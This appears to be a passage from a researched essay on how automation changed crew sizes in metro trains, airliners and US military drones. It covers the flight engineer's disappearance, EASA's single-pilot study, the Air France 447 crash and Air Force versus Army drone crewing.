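
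The authority estimates that new signalling would provide 72% of the gain in capacity and 55% of the gain in reliability before it removes any operators. Full automation, which in this plan includes the doors, would provide 95% of the gain in safety. These forecasts are based on simulations and other cities' experience, but they suggest passengers would get much of the improvement even if the operators stayed.

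Running trains without drivers can also make a line less reliable. When Copenhagen's metro opened in 2002, its above-ground stations had no platform doors and relied on sensors to detect objects on the track. The sensors gave so many false alarms that trains kept stopping unnecessarily, when a driver could often have seen that the track was clear. The city replaced the sensors with platform doors in 2014 and 2015.

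Honolulu's driverless line has had no crash or injury associated with automation since it opened in 2023, according to its project director, Vance Tsuda. That record is good, but it covers only three years on a new elevated line with platform doors. Tsuda also told McMurray that partly automated systems are less safe than fully automated ones, because a person might overlook an open door and let the train leave. The incident at Bank only partly supports this. The attendant missed the trapped coat, but the door's sensors also failed to detect it, so the train would have left even if there had been no attendant.

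## Airliners: from three in the cockpit to two, and the dispute over one

Large passenger aircraft still have two pilots, although automatic systems do most of the flying. One reason is that an airliner with a fault has to keep flying, whereas a metro train can stop in a tunnel while someone decides what to do. But airlines have removed a crew member before. Most big jets of the 1960s and 1970s had a third person in the cockpit, the flight engineer, and that job has almost disappeared.

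### What the automatic systems do

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading, height or path that the pilots have selected. Lawrence Sperry, an American inventor, flew with one in 1913. By 1947 a US military aircraft had crossed from Newfoundland to England and landed under automatic control, in a demonstration on a route that engineers had programmed in advance. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of automated aviation, quotes a magazine report that the crew watched the instruments, played cards and read books.

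A flight management computer, which became common in the 1980s, stores the route and the aircraft's performance data. It calculates economical speeds and altitudes and sends them as targets to the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. If a pilot enters the wrong route, the computer directs the aircraft along it as accurately as it would along the correct one.

For an automatic landing, the autopilot follows radio beams from the runway while an instrument measures the height above the ground. Just before touchdown the system raises the nose and reduces power. A British European Airways jet first landed this way with fare-paying passengers in 1965, at Heathrow. Airlines use automatic landing mainly in fog. It needs suitable equipment on the ground and fairly light crosswinds, so pilots make most landings by hand.

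| Part of the flight | What the automation does | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Calculates speeds, fuel and timings | Enter and check the data; decide whether to go |
| Taxi and takeoff | Sets engine power | Steer, take off by hand, decide whether to abort |
| Climb, cruise and descent | Flies the programmed route | Talk to controllers, avoid storms, change the route, deal with faults |
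| Landing | Can land on a suitable runway | Lower the flaps and wheels; usually land by hand |

FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* includes a photograph of an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself in tests while two pilots held their hands just off the controls. In airline service, though, pilots still taxi and take off manually, and they make the decisions throughout the flight.

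### The flight engineer

The flight engineer usually sat behind the pilots, at a side panel of gauges and switches for the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air systems. The job developed from that of an onboard mechanic. In 1933 Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some of its Fokker aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote stops, according to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). Two years later the airline made a flight engineer part of the crew on its Clipper flying boats.

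In 1948, after a series of crashes, American regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Like the weight limit in the railroads' diesel agreement, this threshold was a crude measure of a crew's workload. The regulators replaced it in 1965 with a test of the crew's actual workload, and certified the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

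The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, wanted three people in the 737 cockpit. After a long trial at United Air Lines, arbitrators ruled in 1970 that the airline should keep the third crew member for its next union contract, because an extra person would improve safety while the aircraft was new. Three other airlines followed United. Aloha Airlines, flying the same model in Hawaii's good weather, won the right to use two pilots in 1971. When Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and the dispute lasted until 1979.

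The regulator certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two, and most airlines that flew it in 1981 used two. ALPA now gives a slightly different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, which says that Boeing required a three-person crew on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. United's 737s carried a third person because of a labour agreement, as diesel locomotives carried a fireman, although the arbitrators did think the extra person made flights safer for a time.

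On larger aircraft the flight engineer still had a full job until manufacturers redesigned the cockpit. For the 757 and 767, Boeing automated much of the engineer's work and put warnings and system information on screens in front of the pilots. It argued that the automatic equipment would monitor the aircraft's systems more reliably than a third person. The union answered that much of the engineer's work would pass to the two pilots, and that the new work would be harder to measure because it would be more mental than physical.

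### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days to complete their work.

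They concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. They thought the same would probably be true of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, which had not yet been certified.

Their main evidence was an analysis of 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, of which 74 involved crew error.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
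|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour, because they flew shorter trips, averaging about 0.9 hours compared with 1.8 for three-person crews. The task force preferred to measure accidents per departure, since most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. McLucas and colleagues therefore called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and judged two-person crews at least as safe.

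Some of the evidence favoured the union. Pilots' voluntary reports suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When a three-person crew spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases, about the share expected if all three kept an equally good lookout. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the crew's size often had to be guessed.

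Measuring workload was harder. Douglas, the manufacturer, had compared the time each task took with the time available, then flown the DC-9-80 on typical airline routes with simulated faults. The task force admitted that the timing method did not measure mental effort, but it found no better method that experts generally accepted. It agreed with the union that crews faced too many distractions, such as calls from the airline and problems in the cabin, and proposed keeping those distractions out of the cockpit, whatever the size of the crew.

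Two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures, so a large difference in safety from three-person jets would probably have appeared in the accident rates. The rates were similar, though that does not prove that a third person never prevents an accident. The railroad regulator that required two-person train crews in 2024 had no comparable record.

After 1981 new airliners came with two-person cockpits, and the union eventually accepted them. Flight engineers stayed on older aircraft such as the Boeing 727, whose systems could not be managed from the pilots' seats, and mostly left when airlines retired those aircraft. FedEx rebuilt some of its DC-10 freighters for two pilots, but few operators thought such a conversion worthwhile. The unions delayed the change on some 737s, but engineers stayed much longer on older jets because of the cost of converting them.

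### One pilot awake during the cruise

The current dispute is about two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. This proposal is for long flights, where airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole trip.

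The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German national aerospace centres to study extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs). *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the work on eMCOs. The researchers surveyed pilots and ran two sets of experiments, one on fatigue and waking in an Airbus A320 simulator and the other on normal flying and failures in an A350 simulator. One pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

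Ordinary flying was not the problem. Pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload alone as comfortable or lower. The difficulties were these:

- **Incapacity.** In an older experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacity as well as a person in the next seat. A cabin attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.
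- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They were also bored throughout.
- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after they wake. A fixed recovery period would deal with this in theory, but most pilots in the A350 simulator found it hard to stay out of things that long when something had gone wrong.
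- **Workload.** A complicated failure could give a lone pilot a great deal to do, though crews varied widely.
- **Cross-checking.** One pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose an unsuitable airport for the diversion. The mistake came to light only when the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together.

The lone pilot must stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

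Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement would be as safe as two pilots in the cockpit, which is a weaker claim than that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so the study could not test whether those systems would solve the problems. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after one pilot had flown alone, but few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

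European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The pilot who slept must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The proposal would make the solo period about three times as long and let the pilot sleep outside the cockpit.

The study also expected no economic benefit, because it assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are. Two pilots could replace three or four on a long flight only if regulators let them stay on duty longer.

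### Manufacturers, airlines and unions

EASA published the study in June 2025 and stopped work on rules for reduced crews. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will reconsider only when manufacturers have developed and tested a "smart cockpit" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and, if necessary, keep the aircraft safe by itself. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) notes that the pause followed strong opposition from unions, but the technical reasons in the study are enough to explain it.

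Manufacturers first raised the idea with the regulator, arguing that cockpits are already so automated that one pilot can manage the cruise. AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research. Airlines have been more cautious in public, although they would get any savings. Cathay Pacific confirmed in 2021 that it was working with Airbus on the concept but said it had not committed to using it.

Pilots' unions want two pilots in the cockpit at all times. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* says the risks of single-pilot flying far outweigh any benefits, and that 80% of people polled want two pilots. The international pilots' federation, quoted in Aviation Line's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, welcomed the European study but called it "not a final verdict". Some of the unions' concerns are shared by specialists in aviation medicine, who have no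 pilots' jobs to protect. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) regard the second pilot as one of the main safeguards against accidents.

The success of two-person crews is little evidence of how well one pilot would do alone. The unions were wrong to warn against removing the flight engineer, but that change left two pilots who could check each other and take over from each other. Going from two to one would remove both safeguards.

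### Automatic landing in an emergency

Some small aircraft can already land without a pilot's help. Garmin, an American electronics company, makes a system that a passenger can start with a button and that can also start itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces by radio what it will do, lands the aircraft, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

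The system made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system switched on. The aircraft's operator said both pilots were conscious and capable but chose to let the system land the plane.

The landing showed that the equipment works in real air traffic, but not that it has saved anyone left without a pilot. A lone airline pilot would need this kind of backup. Installing it on an airliner would be much harder, because the aircraft is heavier, needs longer runways and has more systems that might already have failed. Automatic landing would also address only some of the European study's concerns. It could land the aircraft if the pilot collapsed, but it would not correct an alert pilot who was diverting to the wrong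 airport.

### The malfunctions that crews handle

Accident reports attribute most airline accidents at least partly to human error, but they don't count the accidents that pilots prevent, so they don't show that fewer pilots would mean fewer accidents. A pilot who deals with a failed pump leaves a note for the mechanics, but there may be no record when a pilot notices that the flight computer is about to start a descent too early and corrects it.

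There have been attempts to estimate how often crews step in. Observers who rode in cockpits on ordinary flights found that crews dealt with a malfunction on about one flight in five, as a group of American regulators and industry specialists reported in 2013. NASA researchers later applied that rate to airline flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and compared the result with the number of accidents they attributed to human error:

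244 million flights × 20% ≈ 49 million malfunctions

310 accidents ÷ 49 million malfunctions ≈ 0.0006%

This appears to be the source of a figure often quoted by the pilots' union, ALPA. Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations*, an ALPA paper, says that 99.9994% of malfunctions end without an accident when pilots intervene. It credits teams of at least two pilots with some 50 million safe outcomes.

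The figure is good evidence that faults are routine and that crews nearly always cope. Many of the faults were minor and would have done no harm if ignored, so the figure does not show that pilots prevented 50 million accidents. It also does not show that two pilots are needed, because there were no single-pilot airliners to compare. The 20% rate covers only malfunctions. Corrections to the automation are harder to count, and nobody has a comparably simple figure for them.

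Werfelman (2018) describes a NASA experiment that compared several crew arrangements, including a single pilot, and concluded that human adaptability was critical to recovering from abnormal situations. That is a strong argument against an airliner with nobody in the cockpit, but a weaker one for a second pilot, because the conclusion also applies to single-pilot flights.

### How courts treated the autopilot

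Elish and Hwang found that American law largely went on blaming pilots as machines took over the flying, as one would expect if companies keep pilots to take the blame. They studied court cases from the 1950s onwards, when autopilots became standard on airliners, and the rules that courts relied on.

The most important rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Another requires that a pilot be able to switch off or overpower the autopilot. Under the guidance for small aircraft, test pilots who recognise an autopilot fault must wait before correcting it, for three seconds in the climb, cruise or descent and one second near the ground. The wait is meant to show that a pilot would have time to react. Elish and Hwang knew of no research supporting those times. Such a rule depends on a person who has been watching being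 able to take over almost at once.

Courts blamed pilots for failing to use the autopilot as well as for misusing it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), relatives of people killed in an airliner crash argued that the crew had unknowingly turned off the autopilot by knocking an unguarded switch. The court found for the manufacturer because its manual had warned that this could happen.

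Manufacturers sometimes lost in court. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft maker Piper. There was evidence that the plane's autopilot had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it. Such evidence was rare, because crashes usually destroy it. Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge" because the operator takes on responsibility that designers and managers should share.

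These cases only partly support Elish and Hwang's argument. The pilot in *Klein* could have used the autopilot and did not, so it is hard to say that the pilot lacked control. When an airliner crashed, the airline usually paid. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot fault threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. The appeals court put the burden on the airline to prove that it could not have known of or prevented the cause. A pilot on board therefore offers an airline little financial protection. Manufacturers benefit more, but they do not decide how many pilots an airline employs, and Elish and Hwang found no evidence that anyone kept pilots for this purpose.

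### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish and Hwang use the crash as an example of blame falling on pilots. It is a good test of Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled, and he kept pulling for most of the fall. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

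French investigators published their final report in 2012. They found causes in three areas:

| Area | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Crew | Pulled the nose up; did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed; did not recognise the stall |
| Design | Probes that could ice over; no clear display of the conflicting speeds; guidance on the screens that sometimes called for nose-up; a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed became very low |
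| Training | No practice in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there |

The stall warning was especially confusing. It stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, because the computers treated very low speeds as invalid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

News reports paid less attention to the design. Elish and Hwang point to a CNN report that began with the pilots' errors and mentioned only in its second half that the icing problem was known and not yet fixed. This coverage fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, but the investigators' report fits it much less well because it discussed equipment and training at length.

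The courts eventually went much further than the investigators. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and called the accident a "foretold catastrophe", saying they should have acted sooner on the icing and on pilots' training. Airbus said it would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

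The aircraft could still fly, and the pilots had physical control of it. It would probably have come through safely if they had held its nose and engine power steady. But they lacked clear information and had no practice in the situation they suddenly faced. Elish is right about that, and about the early headlines. The blame did not stay with the pilots, however, though it took the families 17 years to get a conviction. The court's word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings about what the crew did.

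The accident also bears on the argument about having one pilot during cruise. The captain was on a rest break when the speed readings failed, and by the time he returned about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled. Neither of the two qualified pilots at the controls had worked out what was happening. A second pilot therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a mistake, but a pilot flying alone would have had just as little time to understand the problem and nobody awake to ask.

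## American military drones and the pilots who fly them

Military drones have crews even though nobody is aboard, and the US Air Force and Army chose very different people for the job. The Air Force gave its Predator drones, and later the larger Reapers, to officers who had qualified on crewed aircraft and who landed the drones by hand. The Army used enlisted soldiers, who rank below officers, and bought them drones that landed themselves. The Army's Gray Eagle closely resembles the Predator, and General Atomics makes both, so differences between the aircraft do not explain much of why the two services chose differently.

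### The control stations

A Predator pilot sat in a ground control station with a joystick and rudder pedals and watched video from a forward-facing camera. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, notes that pilots used this camera to take off and land, although it showed only 30 degrees of the scene. A sensor operator worked beside the pilot. On long missions, a crew near the runway launched the aircraft over a direct radio link, then handed it to a crew in the United States, who controlled it by satellite. The first crew took it back for landing, because a satellite signal arrives too late for anyone to land by hand.

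The Army's drones began with model aircraft. *AF RPA Training* (Matwick, 2017), a thesis by an Air Force drone pilot, describes how the Army in 1986 told five non-commissioned officers to work out what it could do with drones. They had little money, so they bought remote-control kits, and a hobbyist taught them to fly them. The Army's Hunter drone later needed much the same skill. A soldier stood beside the runway and landed it by eye, using a control box like a hobbyist's. During the rest of the flight, a soldier in a ground station set its height, heading and speed with knobs.

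The Shadow, a smaller Army drone, takes off from a launcher and lands automatically. When Williams studied it, the crew could not see the landing, even through a camera. An observer outside had to tell them when the aircraft was down so that they could stop the engine.

In 2009 the Army started flying a forerunner of the Gray Eagle that was essentially a Predator. Warrant officers, who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, handled takeoff and landing, and enlisted "cruise" operators flew the middle of the mission. At the Army's request, General Atomics then added automatic takeoff and landing and point-and-click controls, which let enlisted soldiers operate the aircraft for the whole mission without warrant officers.

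The Air Force's Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft with a 116-foot wingspan, went further. Planners took over much of the pilot's work by programming the whole flight in advance, from taxiing to landing, while the crew monitored the aircraft and operated its sensors. Preparation could begin 270 days before a flight, and writing and checking the plan took three to five weeks.

| Aircraft | Service | Takeoff and landing | Control in flight | Operator |
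|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Army | By hand, from beside the runway | Knobs | Enlisted |
| Shadow | Army | Launcher; automatic landing | Computer menus | Enlisted |
| Gray Eagle | Army | Automatic | Mouse | Enlisted |
| Predator, Reaper | Air Force | By hand, through a camera; automatic on later Reapers | Stick and pedals, or autopilot | Officer |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | Automatic | Programmed route; keyboard and mouse | Officer, later some enlisted |

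### Accidents by hand and by machine

Williams collected military accident records to find out how often human factors contributed. The term covered both crew mistakes and displays or alarms that misled the crew.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors involved | Aircraft failure involved | Crew errors in landing | Failures of automatic landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 | 16 | 7 | Not fitted |
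| Shadow | 24 | 5 | 10 | None listed | 6 |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 | 156 | 46 | Not fitted |
| Predator | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 | Not fitted |

The Hunter and the Pioneer were hard to land by eye. When either aircraft flew towards the pilot, the left and right controls were reversed from the pilot's point of view. Landing errors figured in nearly half of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors, and in two-thirds of such Pioneer accidents.

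Crew errors in landing figured in 22% of all Hunter accidents. The Shadow's crews made no such errors, but failures of its automatic landing system figured in 25% of all Shadow accidents. Williams did not compare the number of landings, so these figures do not show whether automatic landing was safer. It was safer if Shadows made many more landings per accident.

A pair of Shadow accidents shows how automation can also create new kinds of mistakes. After the landing system failed and a Shadow crashed, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the damaged aircraft never received it. When the same control station took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the waiting command went to that aircraft and stopped its engine. The crew had skipped part of a checklist, but no display clearly showed that the command was still waiting.

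Six of the Predator's eight human-factors accidents involved procedural errors. During one handover between control stations, a crew did the checklist steps out of order and switched off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. In another accident, the pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight. The controls made such mistakes easy. One key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine, and switching off the autopilot took about seven seconds because the pilot had to go through four menus.

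The Global Hawk's best-known accident happened on the ground. In December 1999, one landed at an alternate airport because of a temperature problem, and the crew told it to taxi. They did not know that a software fault had put a taxi speed of 155 knots, nearly 180 miles an hour, into the mission plan. The aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. A pilot with a hand on the throttle would have slowed down, but the Global Hawk's crew could have caught the error only by noticing one wrong number in a plan that had taken weeks to write.

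Williams had only three Global Hawk accidents to study. The Air Force list contained only the most serious accidents, while the Army's also included minor ones. Many records were only a sentence long, partly because the Army had until recently classed drones as vehicles, and Williams sometimes had to rely on personal judgement to classify the accidents. In *The Role of Human Causal Factors*, Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) found human error in 18 of 56 accidents from the same Army database, and warned that other researchers might assign the causes differently.

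The records are therefore good evidence of which mistakes each design made possible, but they cannot show whether officers or enlisted soldiers flew more safely. The Predator had the largest share of accidents involving human factors, even though experienced pilots flew it. However, that share would also be larger if its engine and electronics failed less often than those of the cheaper Army drones.

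### Why the Air Force wanted pilots

The Air Force took the Predator over from the Army in the mid-1990s. Its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, thought the Army had a poor safety record with drones and intended to treat the Predator like any other aircraft. He assigned experienced pilots to it, whether or not they wanted to go. Matwick quotes him as saying, "If this program fails, it won't be because of our pilots." A later chief of staff, General John Jumper, recalled that the Air Force had worried about losing the program if it crashed too many Predators.

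Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rated to Fly*, from about 2008, gives the official reasons for using pilots. Large drones needed pilots with instrument training to fly in airspace that civil authorities control. The Air Force also believed that "rated" officers, who had completed its full pilot training, were better prepared to fly close to crewed aircraft and to use weapons when there was little time to decide.

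The argument about airspace was sound, because a drone's pilot cannot look out of a window for other aircraft, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration still considered collision-avoidance technology immature. The Army largely avoided the problem by keeping its Gray Eagles in combat zones and restricted airspace. When it wanted more access to ordinary airspace, it too gave its operators more training in instrument flight. But instrument flight is one part of a pilot's training, and the Army taught it to enlisted soldiers.

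The argument about weapons is harder to assess because Matwick does not compare how well the two services' crews chose targets, which would test the Air Force's claim about judgement. The Army evidently did not think that the person at the controls had to be an officer with a pilot's training. Its Gray Eagle can carry four Hellfire missiles, and an enlisted soldier can operate both the aircraft and its weapons while officers or warrant officers supervise.

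### A pilot who was not allowed to fly

In 2006, the Air Force put someone who had not finished pilot training through the ordinary Predator course. A lieutenant named Leslie had dropped out of pilot training because of motion sickness, which hardly matters in a control station on the ground. Leslie received no special preparation and passed the course, including the final flight test.

The squadron did not let Leslie fly after graduation. Its record-keeping system had no category for a Predator pilot who was not a rated pilot, and nobody had decided whether such a person should get flight pay. Leslie did intelligence work instead until that October, when the Air Force cancelled the trial without explanation. Leslie then moved to a job with missiles.

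The Air Force soon had better evidence than a single graduate. In January 2009 it began training volunteers, some with no flying background, specifically as drone pilots. In the programme that followed, students flew a small aeroplane for 39 hours and did most of their other training in classrooms and simulators. Matwick counted 917 graduates by 2017. The training cost about $65,000 a person, not counting the course on a particular drone, compared with about $560,000 for traditional pilot training. In a 1998 survey, Predator pilots had called experience in crewed aircraft essential. The graduates' combat record suggests that those pilots were wrong, although the new programme still included some real flying.

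### The explanation from service culture

The political scientist Caitlin Lee argues that competing norms in Air Force culture caused the service's "uneven and halting approach" to the Predator. Matwick makes a similar argument about training. Pilots ran the Air Force and had built their careers on flying, so a drone that anyone could fly threatened their standing. Robert Gates, who led the Central Intelligence Agency in the early 1990s and later became Defense Secretary, remembered asking the Air Force to develop drones and being told that people joined to fly aeroplanes.

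Charles Lyon, then a brigadier general, argued with unusual frankness that the Air Force would give up its authority over what happens in the air if anyone of any rank in any service could fly a drone. This argument is direct evidence of a professional interest like the one the railway firemen's union defended. American service members have no union to bargain for them, but senior pilots did not need one because they wrote the rules themselves.

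Air Force culture better explains why pilots were chosen to operate drones than why the Predator had a stick and pedals. The Predator first flew in 1994, before the Air Force took it over, so the Air Force inherited the design. The Air Force also accepted the Global Hawk, which has no stick, and assigned pilots to that too. It was evidently willing to let a computer do the flying as long as an officer with a pilot's training was in charge.

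Elish's dissertation *24/7*, based on fourteen months of fieldwork around Air Force drones, argues that the way people and machines divided the work was "neither obvious nor necessary". The Army's crews are good evidence for this, because they did similar work with similar aircraft, but the Army divided the work between people and machines differently.

The Army's arrangement had problems too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined both services in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017). It found that 61 of the Army's 73 drone units had flown less than half of their minimum training hours in 2015. Drones had more mishaps than the Army's other aircraft, and Army officials blamed this partly on the lack of training. Some units had no suitable airspace where they were based, so their drones stayed in storage. Automatic landing had simplified the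 operators' job, but they still needed to practise the rest of it.

### The shortage of pilots

A drone can need more crew than a crewed aircraft because it can stay up for a day or longer, so crews have to take turns. The Air Force wanted ten crews for each "combat line", a near-continuous patrol by one drone at a time, and commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan kept asking for more patrols.

The Air Force could not supply enough drone pilots. GAO reported that the number required had more than quadrupled since 2008. In March 2016, pilots on temporary loan from crewed aircraft filled 37% of the positions, and Air Force staff said no other career field relied on temporary personnel to that extent. Many of those pilots had not chosen drones and expected to return to their old aircraft.

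The work also drove people away. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. The researchers linked the stress more often to long and erratic shifts than to combat. Byrnes surveyed 114 pilots and sensor operators and attributed departures to overwork, a bias towards traditional aviation and the institution's reluctance to help. The survey had no comparison group of other aircrew, who might have made some of the same complaints.

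GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, published three years after its first report, found that the Air Force still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators. It was also short of instructors because it had based their number on a course of 49 training days, which had since grown to 83. By May 2024 the Air Force had ended the shortage without automating the pilots' job. It had created a separate career for drone pilots, offered bonuses of up to $35,000 a year and kept more of its people. It had filled 115% of its authorised drone pilot posts and no longer borrowed pilots from crewed aircraft.

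### Enlisted pilots for the Global Hawk

As early as 2003, a Senate committee asked the Air Force to use warrant officers as drone pilots. In December 2015 Deborah James, the civilian head of the Air Force, ordered it to train enlisted pilots for the Global Hawk, the unarmed drone that left its pilot the least flying to do. Four began the course in October 2016, and three finished the following spring. The Air Force later told Congress that the Global Hawk was the ideal place to start.

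Enlisted pilots took the same training as officers. This undermined the argument for requiring officers, since anyone who passed had shown the same skills. As Matwick points out, it also made the higher cost of officers hard to justify. But admitting enlisted pilots did not directly ease the pilot shortage, because the training school had limited places and each enlisted student took one that would have gone to an officer.

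Congress wanted enlisted pilots to fly most Global Hawk missions by September 2020. It also told the Air Force to use a significant number of enlisted people across its drone fleet. Matwick feared that the wording would instead encourage the Air Force to keep enlisted pilots away from the Reaper, in case they came to dominate the career.

### Automatic landing for the Reaper

General Atomics first landed a Reaper automatically on 27 June 2012, at its own airfield in California. By September it had done so 106 times, according to *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability* (Rees, 2012). The company had adapted the system from the Gray Eagle's, which had already made more than 10,000 automatic takeoffs and landings.

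Air Force pilots landed the Reaper by hand for another six years. The service made its first automatic landing with one on 7 August 2018, FlightGlobal reported. On 3 August 2021, during a routine training flight, the 489th Attack Squadron, an operational unit, became the first attack squadron in its wing to use the system (Bernard, 2021, *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*).

The technology was not the main obstacle, since a closely related aircraft already had it. Conversion cost is not a convincing explanation either. Congress provided $15 million towards the work in 2017. Matwick estimated that teaching one pilot to launch and land a Reaper took 32 days and cost about $99,000:

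$15 million ÷ $99,000 ≈ 150 pilots

If that sum covered most of the work, the Air Force could have recovered it by not having to put about 150 pilots through the course. The actual cost may have been higher, and the aircraft and control stations needed other upgrades at about the same time. Still, the Air Force was short of pilots, which gave it a strong reason to move faster. It probably delayed partly because it valued pilots' skill, though Matwick cites no record of anyone rejecting automatic landing for that reason.

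The system still needed a crew. Pilots had to take classes, pass a test, practise emergencies in a simulator and make local flights before they could use it. In July 2023, students landed two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite link. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, that a human crew still had to ensure the safety of the flight.

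Most of the people who no longer had to travel had worked at the aircraft's end of the satellite link. When a Reaper lands itself, the delay in the satellite signal does not matter, so the Air Force no longer needed a separate crew and control station beside the runway. It had previously sent about 55 maintenance workers with the Reapers and their equipment, but it sent ten for the 2023 exercise.

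### From flying to watching and planning

Once the aircraft can keep itself in the air, the pilot mainly has to anticipate what it will do. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021) explains this from experience. Cantwell, an Air Force general, moved from the F-16 fighter to a version of the Global Hawk that NATO flies from Sicily.

The pilot's most important task is to prepare for a lost connection. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a plan the pilot has already given it, typically to fly to a holding area and wait. If the plan is to wait three hours before returning to base, but the aircraft has fuel for only two, it will circle until the engine stops. The pilot therefore has to keep updating the plan during the flight as fuel, weather and threats change.

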